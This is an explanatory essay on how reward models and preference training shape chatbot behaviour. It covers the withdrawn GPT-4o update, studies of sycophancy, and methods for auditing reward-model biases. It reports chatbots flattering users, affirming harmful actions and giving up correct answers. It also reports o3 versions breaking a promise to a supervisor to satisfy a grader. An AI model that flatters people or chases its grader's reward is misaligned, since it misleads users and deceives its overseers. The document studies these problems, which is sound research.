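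Cheng and colleagues then trained a Llama model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's. People preferred the new answers for 40% of prompts and the original ones for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who preferred the less human-like answers often called them less wordy or more to the point, so brevity may have mattered as much as tone. Others found the original model friendlier and more engaging.

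Warmth seems to have helped ChatGPT with the medical evaluators, who were reading answers to worried patients, but it may only get in the way when somebody wants help with code. A reward model trained on a mixture of requests could learn to penalize a personal tone everywhere. Human-written answers scored higher than chatbot answers to the same prompts on HumT, a measure of human-like tone, so such a reward model would tend to score human originals lower because of their tone.

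RewardBench, a common test for reward models, could hide this problem. In one of its sets of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A reward model could do well on that set by penalizing "I", without checking the mathematics.

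## Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

People may also prefer a chatbot's answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI first explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

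The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### How the update changed the reward

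OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the shift, since it can favour agreeable answers.

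A modest change in the weights can be enough to reverse the direction of training. Let x measure how strongly an answer agrees with the user, with a standard normal distribution before training. Suppose the primary signal gives a reward of −0.1x, the thumbs ratings give 0.3x, and the thumbs ratings have a weight of w in the total. The combined reward is

(1 − w)(−0.1x) + w(0.3x) = (0.4w − 0.1)x.

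With a KL coefficient of 0.1, ideal training moves the mean of x to 4w − 1. At a weight w of 0.2, the trained model agrees slightly less than before (a mean of −0.2). At 0.3 it agrees slightly more (0.2), and at 0.5 the mean is one standard deviation higher than before training. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.

A thumbs-up also differs from the comparisons in most preference data. The user, who is the person being flattered, rates one answer with nothing beside it, so the rating doesn't show whether a franker answer would have been rated higher.

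### Favourable tests and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

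The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These partly measured the same approval that the update's training rewarded, so the trial wasn't an independent check.

Fresh comparisons would have exposed the overly vivid stories in the earlier example, but OpenAI's fresh feedback on the update was favourable, as would be expected if flattery were a supernormal stimulus. Within two days of the full release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, were unfavourable. Users may have enjoyed a few flattering answers and then tired of them, or the trial may have been too small or too crude to detect their irritation. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which didn't account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

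OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. It would put much more weight on long-term satisfaction in training. It planned to let users choose among several personalities, which could bring the flattery back if people choose a flattering one.

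### Agreement in preference data

Well before the update, there was evidence that raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one test, when the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

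To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the raters' choices with the formula

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a sum of named features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

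Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer with a 6-point advantage would win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. Ideal training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by about 11.

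In ordinary conversations, however, users are often right, so an answer that matches their beliefs may simply be a good one. The formula accounts for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. Edited pairs test reward models more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such pairs and included agreement among their five features.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to compare an answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. Claude 2's reward model scored it above the bare correction 95% of the time. Since reward models tend to favour fuller answers, the bare correction may have scored lower more because it lacked an explanation than because it disagreed with the user. The explained correction usually scored higher than the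 agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show that a persuasive false answer can fool raters even without flattery. Someone who holds the misconception might choose the answer that agrees with it more often.

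Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made one model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But Claude 2 itself gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning trained it with the same reward model.

In a harder test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because the model sometimes produced no truthful answer. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

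Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases agreement. With light training, the direction depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the starting model's answers. If the starting model agrees with the user in a share p of its answers, that covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward when it agrees − average reward when it doesn't).

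Agreement therefore rises at first whenever agreeing answers score higher on average. The effect of heavy optimization depends more on the few highest-scoring answers, which may favour agreement when the averages don't, or the reverse. Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy, which is to penalize agreement just enough to stop it from rising.

Raters may be rewarding a kind tone more than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they weren't measurably more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A small difference could have gone undetected.

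### How often chatbots and people take the user's side

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check, so researchers compare chatbots with human advisers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, between March and August 2025. The journal *Science* published an expanded version under the same title in 2026, with a third experiment on how flattery affects users.

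On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, according to the *Science* article, but its chart shows this as a difference from the human rate, so the figure seems to be in percentage points. That would put the models' rate at about 87%. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, interprets the result the same way and gives 94% as the highest rate for any model.

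The earlier 11-fold increase in odds would turn a rate of 39% into about 88%. A preference that wins only 56% of comparisons could therefore account for the whole difference, although this calculation doesn't show that it did.

The rates cover only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, typically about 885 of the 3,027. Cheng and colleagues also tried various ways of counting the other answers and report that models still affirmed users much more than people did.

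The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate of siding with the poster is 0% by design. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position.

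### The effects on users

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a single reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering version changed their ratings on seven-point scales.

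| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the flattering one. In the live chats, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

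Training could amplify the seemingly small 0.46-point difference in quality. The margin of error implies that individual ratings in the live chats had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.37. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the flattering style by about 40.

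However, the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from unfair criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Flattery as a supernormal stimulus

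The comparison to supernormal stimuli fits flattering advice better than it fits poems, because advice has a clearer purpose. Most people who ask for advice want an outside view that might correct their own.

The models affirmed users more than the human advisers did, but the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. A friend may take your side in a quarrel more often than a stranger on Reddit does, so the models' answers may not have been much more affirming than what people usually hear.

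It is less clear that users prefer excessive approval. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, which doesn't show whether people like a great deal of approval more than a moderate amount. A better test would vary the amount in several steps, as Ross-Smith did with the thickness of the rods. The withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that liking can rise with approval and then fall at the extreme, as the chicks' pecking did.

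Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again, but they wrote more with the challenging one and felt they had learned more. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. If making the default model more validating would add little to its appeal, people's liking for validation may already have levelled off.

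The evidence of harm is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where many people had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after the advice, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

Participants often called both the flattering chatbot and the critical one "objective" or "fair", at about the same rate. They may have liked the flattering one partly because they didn't notice the flattery, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences could change if they did. By contrast, a supernormal stimulus, such as the red rod for gull chicks, would normally keep its appeal.

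### The value of warmth

A supportive answer can be a good one, because a frightened person may need reassurance before advice. The health professionals who preferred ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions also rated them much higher for empathy.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied both the tone of the response and whether it took the user's side. Taking the user's side affected whether people thought they were in the right and wanted to repair the conflict, but friendly wording made no measurable difference to either. A developer could therefore try to penalize unwarranted approval while keeping the warmth, provided the training data contained enough warm answers that disagreed with the user.

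Some of what researchers measure as sycophancy is reasonable behaviour. A person or a chatbot should become less sure of an answer when an expert disagrees with it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour and that researchers haven't tested whether people perceive the measured behaviour as sycophantic.

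### Sycophancy before preference training

Most sycophancy may not begin in preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). The table gives the models' average score on each of three tests. For stated opinions, a score of 50% would be neutral.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
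|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering or evasive personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The large rise in flattering advice came before preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on stated opinions, came after preference training, when OLMo 3 trained on tasks with automatically checked answers.

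These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. Many of the example answers also came from larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. If those models' raters favored agreement, that preference could have passed to the small models through the examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

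Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy. Training that makes a model more confident can make it look less sycophantic even if users influence it just as much. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's suggestion 10%, its lead in log probability is log 7, or 1.95. A suggestion that removes 1.5 of this lead leaves the answer unchanged. At 40% and 20%, the lead is only 0.69, and the same suggestion reverses the answer.

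Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that a claim in the question already influenced every base model, with a professor's claim having more effect than an unreliable person's. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training abandoned them more often. The base models Yang tested gave in frequently, possibly because the users in that test offered arguments and sources.

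The tendency to give in to a plain objection seems to come from later training. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues that traced most of the increase to the preference stage.

### Pleasing people and seeking reward

A chatbot can learn to flatter people because flattering answers earned higher rewards in training, even if it has no information about how developers score it. In reward-seeking, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing the two.

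They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't),

where logit means the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive result means the model follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows the users. To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

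They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The rates for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

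This is good evidence of reward-seeking in those versions of o3, but the tests covered coding tasks and OpenAI didn't release those versions. Højmark and colleagues note that in ordinary chat a model could rely on what satisfies users and still reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

The GPT-4o incident doesn't show whether the model had learned to please users or to seek reward, because users' thumbs ratings were part of the grading and both would have produced the same answers. The same method could separate them with documents in which users enjoy praise but the grader rewards blunt criticism. A model that had learned to please users would keep praising them, while a reward-seeking model would become blunt.

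### Sycophancy in newer models

Many of the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 are now out of date, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with Sonnet 5.5, also gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, Anthropic's name for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

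Instructions can also reduce sycophancy without further training. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee describes, telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut the number of answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

Such an instruction, or a penalty on agreement during training, could also make a chatbot criticize people who are right. The r/AmITheAsshole posts that Cheng and colleagues used can't show this because the forum had judged every poster to be at fault, so a chatbot that always blamed the user would get a perfect score. Adding posts where the forum sided with the poster would catch both undeserved agreement and undeserved criticism.

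## Ways to find out which features a reward model rewards

Agreement, warmth and length often rise together in a chatbot's answer, so a high score doesn't show which of them raised it. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one feature at a time, by scoring human originals alongside AI outputs, or by looking for patterns in the preference data. They can also search for outputs with extreme scores and compare a generator before and after preference training.

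### Changing one feature by several amounts

The most direct test uses edited copies. A researcher picks a feature, such as vividness, and measures it in many human originals to find its normal range. The researcher then edits each original into several versions, some well outside that range, and scores them all with the reward model. People who didn't contribute to the training data compare the same versions blind.

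Plotting scores against the strength of an edit gives what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve. The tests that added jargon or lists to chatbot answers made only one edit per text, which gives two points on the curve. The audit of facial attributes used several strengths but summarized the results in a single correlation, which can't show where the curve bends.

Suppose vividness, x, follows a standard normal distribution in human originals, so about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. One reward model has learned the reward 0.5x. Another has learned −0.1x², which favours typical vividness. As in the earlier example, the real value is x − x²/6, and the log-odds that people choose one version over another are half the difference in real value. The table shows how often each version would beat an original with x = 0.

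| Vividness of the edited version | Predicted by the reward 0.5x | Predicted by the reward −0.1x² | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 40% | 66% |
| 4 | 88% | 17% | 66% |
| 6 | 95% | 3% | 50% |

Within the human range, the reward 0.5x roughly matches what people choose. Above that range, the reward keeps rising while people's liking levels off and then falls, which indicates that the reward model will favor exaggeration. The typicality reward instead falls on both sides of the average.

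A study with 100 independent comparisons could detect the difference. People would split evenly between versions at x = 2 and x = 4, while the reward 0.5x predicts that 73% will pick the more vivid one. If the true split is even, the observed share will differ from 50% by more than 10 percentage points only about one time in 20.

As with the edited faces, the result depends on the starting point. Moving a dull original from x = −2 to x = 0 raises its score under both rewards. Moving it further, to x = 2, doubles the gain under the reward 0.5x but cancels it under the typicality reward.

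If people keep choosing outputs more often as the score rises, the reward model has extrapolated their preferences correctly, though the feature could still be a supernormal stimulus for them.

Sometimes researchers can decide in advance that a feature shouldn't affect the score. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compares how reward models perform on matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the models were 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences on the African American Language texts.

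### Edits that change more than intended

Researchers usually have a language model make the edits, but it may also correct the spelling or add a sentence. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by having the model rewrite the text a second time to reverse the intended edit.

Suppose a reward model gives a gloomy film review a score of 1.0. A language model rewrites the review to be cheerful, which adds 0.3, but also corrects its spelling, which adds 0.5, so the rewrite scores 1.8. Comparing the rewrite with the original would put the value of cheerfulness at 0.8. If the language model then makes the rewrite gloomy again and leaves the spelling corrected, the new version scores 1.5. The two rewrites differ by 0.3, which is the true value of cheerfulness.

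The method works only if both rewrites make the same unintended changes. If the cheerful rewrite adds exclamation marks and the gloomy one removes them, the estimate still includes the effect of the punctuation.

### Scoring human originals and AI outputs together

Scoring whole works shows the combined effect of all their features. The score gap between an AI output and a human original predicts a win rate, which researchers can compare with people's blind choices. If a reward model scored GPT-4o's short stories 2.0 higher than the prize-winning originals, it would predict that readers prefer the GPT-4o stories 88% of the time. Readers actually preferred them 67% of the time, so that reward model would overstate their appeal.

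The best-known experiment of this kind used AI judges, which are chatbots told to choose between two texts. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models chose items described by AI more often than people did. Their experiment covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each described every item, and the same five then chose between the AI description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the item counts.

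For product descriptions, the AI judges chose GPT-4's version over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people chose it 36% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these rates correspond to a gap of 1.2 to 2.9 in favour of GPT-4 for the AI judges and 0.6 in favour of the human writer for people. Developers who used such judges to label training data would get labels that reverse the human preference.

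The human data in this comparison are weaker. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), explains that the people were research assistants and calls their results preliminary. In that version, people also favoured GPT-4's paper abstracts, by 167 choices to 88 (about 65%). This is well within the range of the AI judges (52% to 82%), so the team called the evidence of bias inconclusive for papers. Length probably mattered little for the abstracts, because the researchers had told the models to match the length of the human ones after finding that they otherwise wrote two to three times as much.

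AI judges also respond to the order of the texts. Żatuchin found that Llama 3.1 70B picked the first of two product descriptions 92% of the time when judging one model's work. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which stops position from favouring either side but pulls the results towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the AI text in 90% of the rest. Because the AI text comes first half the time, this judge chooses it in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%, of all cases. The published rates may therefore understate the real preference for AI text.

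A model might favour AI text because it recognizes its own writing. To test this, Żatuchin compared how models judged their own descriptions with how they judged those of other models, after allowing for how popular each writer was and how much each judge liked AI text in general. Models favoured their own work by 1.9 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The data are consistent with a preference of up to about 4 points, but even that is small compared with the gap between AI judges and people. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and notes that the question is relevant to its business.

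Other work has found a stronger bias toward a model's own writing. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an abstract reporting that models screening résumés favored the ones they had written over those by people or other models, even when the quality of the content was controlled. The reported bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%.

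These judges were chatbots following a prompt, so the results may not carry over to reward models, though some evidence suggests that reward models have a similar bias. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a test in which reward models ranked answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from the language model it was built on, or from a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did. But the test included no human answers.

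Training data can instead teach a reward model to score human-edited text above AI drafts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that language models preferred their own writing to the work of Nobel laureates. It also describes reward models trained on 1,282 AI drafts paired with expert-edited versions, with the edited version always labeled as better. These reward models judged writing quality better than GPT-4o on a test that included pairs of human and AI texts.

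### Finding features in preference data

The tests so far require somebody to think of a feature first. Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to find features in the preference data itself in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). They start by converting both answers in a pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style, and subtracting one from the other.

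They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to reconstruct each difference from a short list of features. It has 32 features per dataset, and only about four can be active for a typical pair. Because of this limit, each feature tends to represent a recognizable contrast, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. Another then applies the description to up to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't fit. Finally, they estimate how each remaining feature affects the raters' choices, using the formula

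P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(a + βz + γ × difference in length),

where z is the strength of the feature in A compared with B and β is its weight. The length term works like LMArena's style control.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate in LMArena's votes by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Jokes and informal language raised the win rate on Reddit, but raters in a dataset from Anthropic penalized flippant jokes. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would get conflicting signals about tone.

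The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so they also show which features differ within pairs, and therefore which preferences a dataset can measure. Raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and the two answers in a pair differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote several answers meant to express diverse values, and these differed mostly in content.

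Correlated features remain a problem. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic, even in answers to questions about it.

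Movva and colleagues tested one feature more directly. LMArena users often voted against refusals of harmful requests, so the researchers reversed the winner in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. It scored 46% on a safety test, compared with 9% for the starting model and 25% for random guessing. The reward model had evidently learned from the votes against refusals.

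The named features predicted raters' choices less well than an ordinary reward model did, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.77. (AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.) The method is also much better at detecting a preference for lists than a preference for accuracy, because embeddings are unlikely to register whether an answer is right. The researchers therefore left out questions with objectively correct answers.

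Starting with a fixed list of traits makes datasets easier to compare. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets favoured polite answers, while general arena votes showed almost no such preference. But a fixed list can't reveal effects that nobody thought to look for, such as the penalty on sustainability.

Patterns in the data don't prove which features a particular reward model uses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built in so that people can read its features. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respect. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers instead train a system to condense a reward model into a readable list of criteria.

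The same kind of search can expose weak tests of reward models, like the mathematics problems where the word "I" identified the wrong answers. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts in the pairs of answers that RewardBench 2 uses to grade reward models. It found that opening like a teacher predicted the winning answer to mathematics questions, and that using headings predicted the winning answer to questions on factual accuracy.

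### Searching for extreme scores

A reward model can score any text, including text that no rater would see. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

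Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both scored some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words had appeared mostly in rejected answers, which would be another case of a correlated feature.

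The reward models also tended to score common words higher. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was. The effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, and in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This is some evidence that reward models reward familiarity itself, although the test covered only single words.

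Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements from a website where people choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, two rankings agree on (1 + τ)/2 of pairs, so the reward models' rankings matched people's on about 65% of pairs and one another's on about 78%. Some of the mismatch with people may come from the website, which showed pictures and let people vote for personal favourites.

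Movva and colleagues doubt that one-word answers reveal much about ordinary prompts. Even a real flaw might not matter in training, because the KL penalty discourages strange outputs. With a KL coefficient of β, an output that starts out N times rarer than another needs a reward advantage of β × log N to become equally common. If β is 0.1, an output that starts out a billion times rarer needs an advantage of about 2.1. The generator also has to produce an output at least occasionally during training before the reward can make it more likely.

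*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automated search for flaws in realistic answers. A language model reads answers with their scores and guesses which features raise the scores. Other models then rewrite answers with and without each feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answers without it. The system then generates and tests variations on the best candidate features.

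Wang and colleagues searched a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, for biases on 20 topics. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 held up when different models did the rewriting. On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search found this by accident, after a typing error in one sampled answer led it to try misspellings, then doubled words, then extra spaces. Misspellings and doubled words lowered the score, but the extra spaces raised it.

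A more worrying case involved questions about events that never happened. Adding invented details to the answers raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which would normally predict a win rate of about 93%, but the AI judge preferred these versions only 16% of the time.

The results depended on the choice of prompts. List formatting added 0.02 to the reward on a broad mixture of prompts but 2.30 on requests for how-to guides, so a test on mixed prompts alone would have missed the preference.

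### Comparing stages of training

A feature that a reward model favours may already be common in the generator's outputs before preference training begins. Testing the generator at each training stage shows when the feature appeared. Such tests showed that three small open models learned to flatter largely from example answers.

The results can also serve as a check on the other tests. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers contain a feature, 40% do after training on example answers, and 60% do after preference training. Preference training then raises the log-odds of the feature by 0.81. Under ideal training with a KL coefficient of 0.1, that corresponds to an effective reward advantage of 0.081, or a win rate of 52%. If the reward model gives the feature an extra 0.5 in tests with edited copies, training probably stopped well short of the ideal solution, or something else in the reward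 worked against the feature.

The effect of later training is clearest when comparing versions of one model. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models for favouring their own group and disparaging others. Nearly all the base models did both, but only some of the models with later training did. This suggests that later training can reduce a bias that comes from human text, but differences in the models' size and training data may also play a part.

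Even a change that clearly appears during preference training may not come from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the values favoured by ten leading reward models varied with the language model each was built on. To separate the raters' influence from the base model's, researchers need to train reward models on the same comparisons but from different base models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) comes close to this with three Skywork reward models that share a training procedure but have different base models.

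### Choosing an independent judge

Most of these tests compare the reward model with some other judgement of value, and people disagree about whose judgement to use for creative work. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and general readers differed over the same excerpts. If trained writers like vividness best at x = 1 and general readers at x = 4, a reward model that favours x = 3 over x = 1 is rewarding exaggeration by the writers' standard and improvement by the general readers'.

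AI judges are cheap, but they can hide the biases researchers are looking for. The search by Wang and colleagues keeps a feature only if the AI judge rates it unfavorably. If the judge and the reward model both favor AI prose, as Laurito's results suggest they might, the search will discard that bias as harmless.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids this by starting from pairs in which the reward model disagrees with a human choice, then checking each suspected feature by editing the answers in both directions. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases in AI judges, tests its findings on questions with objectively correct answers, where a biased choice is an error. Poems and stories have no correct answers, so a dose-response test on them should plot trained and general readers' choices as separate curves.

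## Rewarding likeness to human originals

When a test shows that a reward model overrates a feature, developers can subtract that feature from the score, as Mannering and colleagues did with attractiveness, but this corrects only known faults. A broader remedy is to add an anchor, a part of the reward that doesn't depend on appeal. One candidate is likeness to human originals, which researchers have tried to reward using AI-image detectors, comparisons that always favor human work, and experts' edits of AI text.

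### Detectors as a reward

A candid snapshot can look entirely real and still get a low score from a reward model for lack of beauty. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, therefore rewarded an image generator for pictures that detectors of AI images take for photographs. Their system has two parts. A small language model (Qwen3-4B) expands the user's prompt, and FLUX.1-dev draws the picture. Each picture gets three scores:

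- Forensic-Chat, a detector, looks for visible signs of AI such as greasy skin or malformed hands. Its score is the probability it gives to "real" rather than "fake".
- OmniAID, another detector, looks for noise and frequency patterns that viewers can't see. Its score is one minus the probability that the picture is fake.
- Long-CLIP measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

The system puts the scores on a common scale and adds them:

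advantage = sum over the three scores of (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation.

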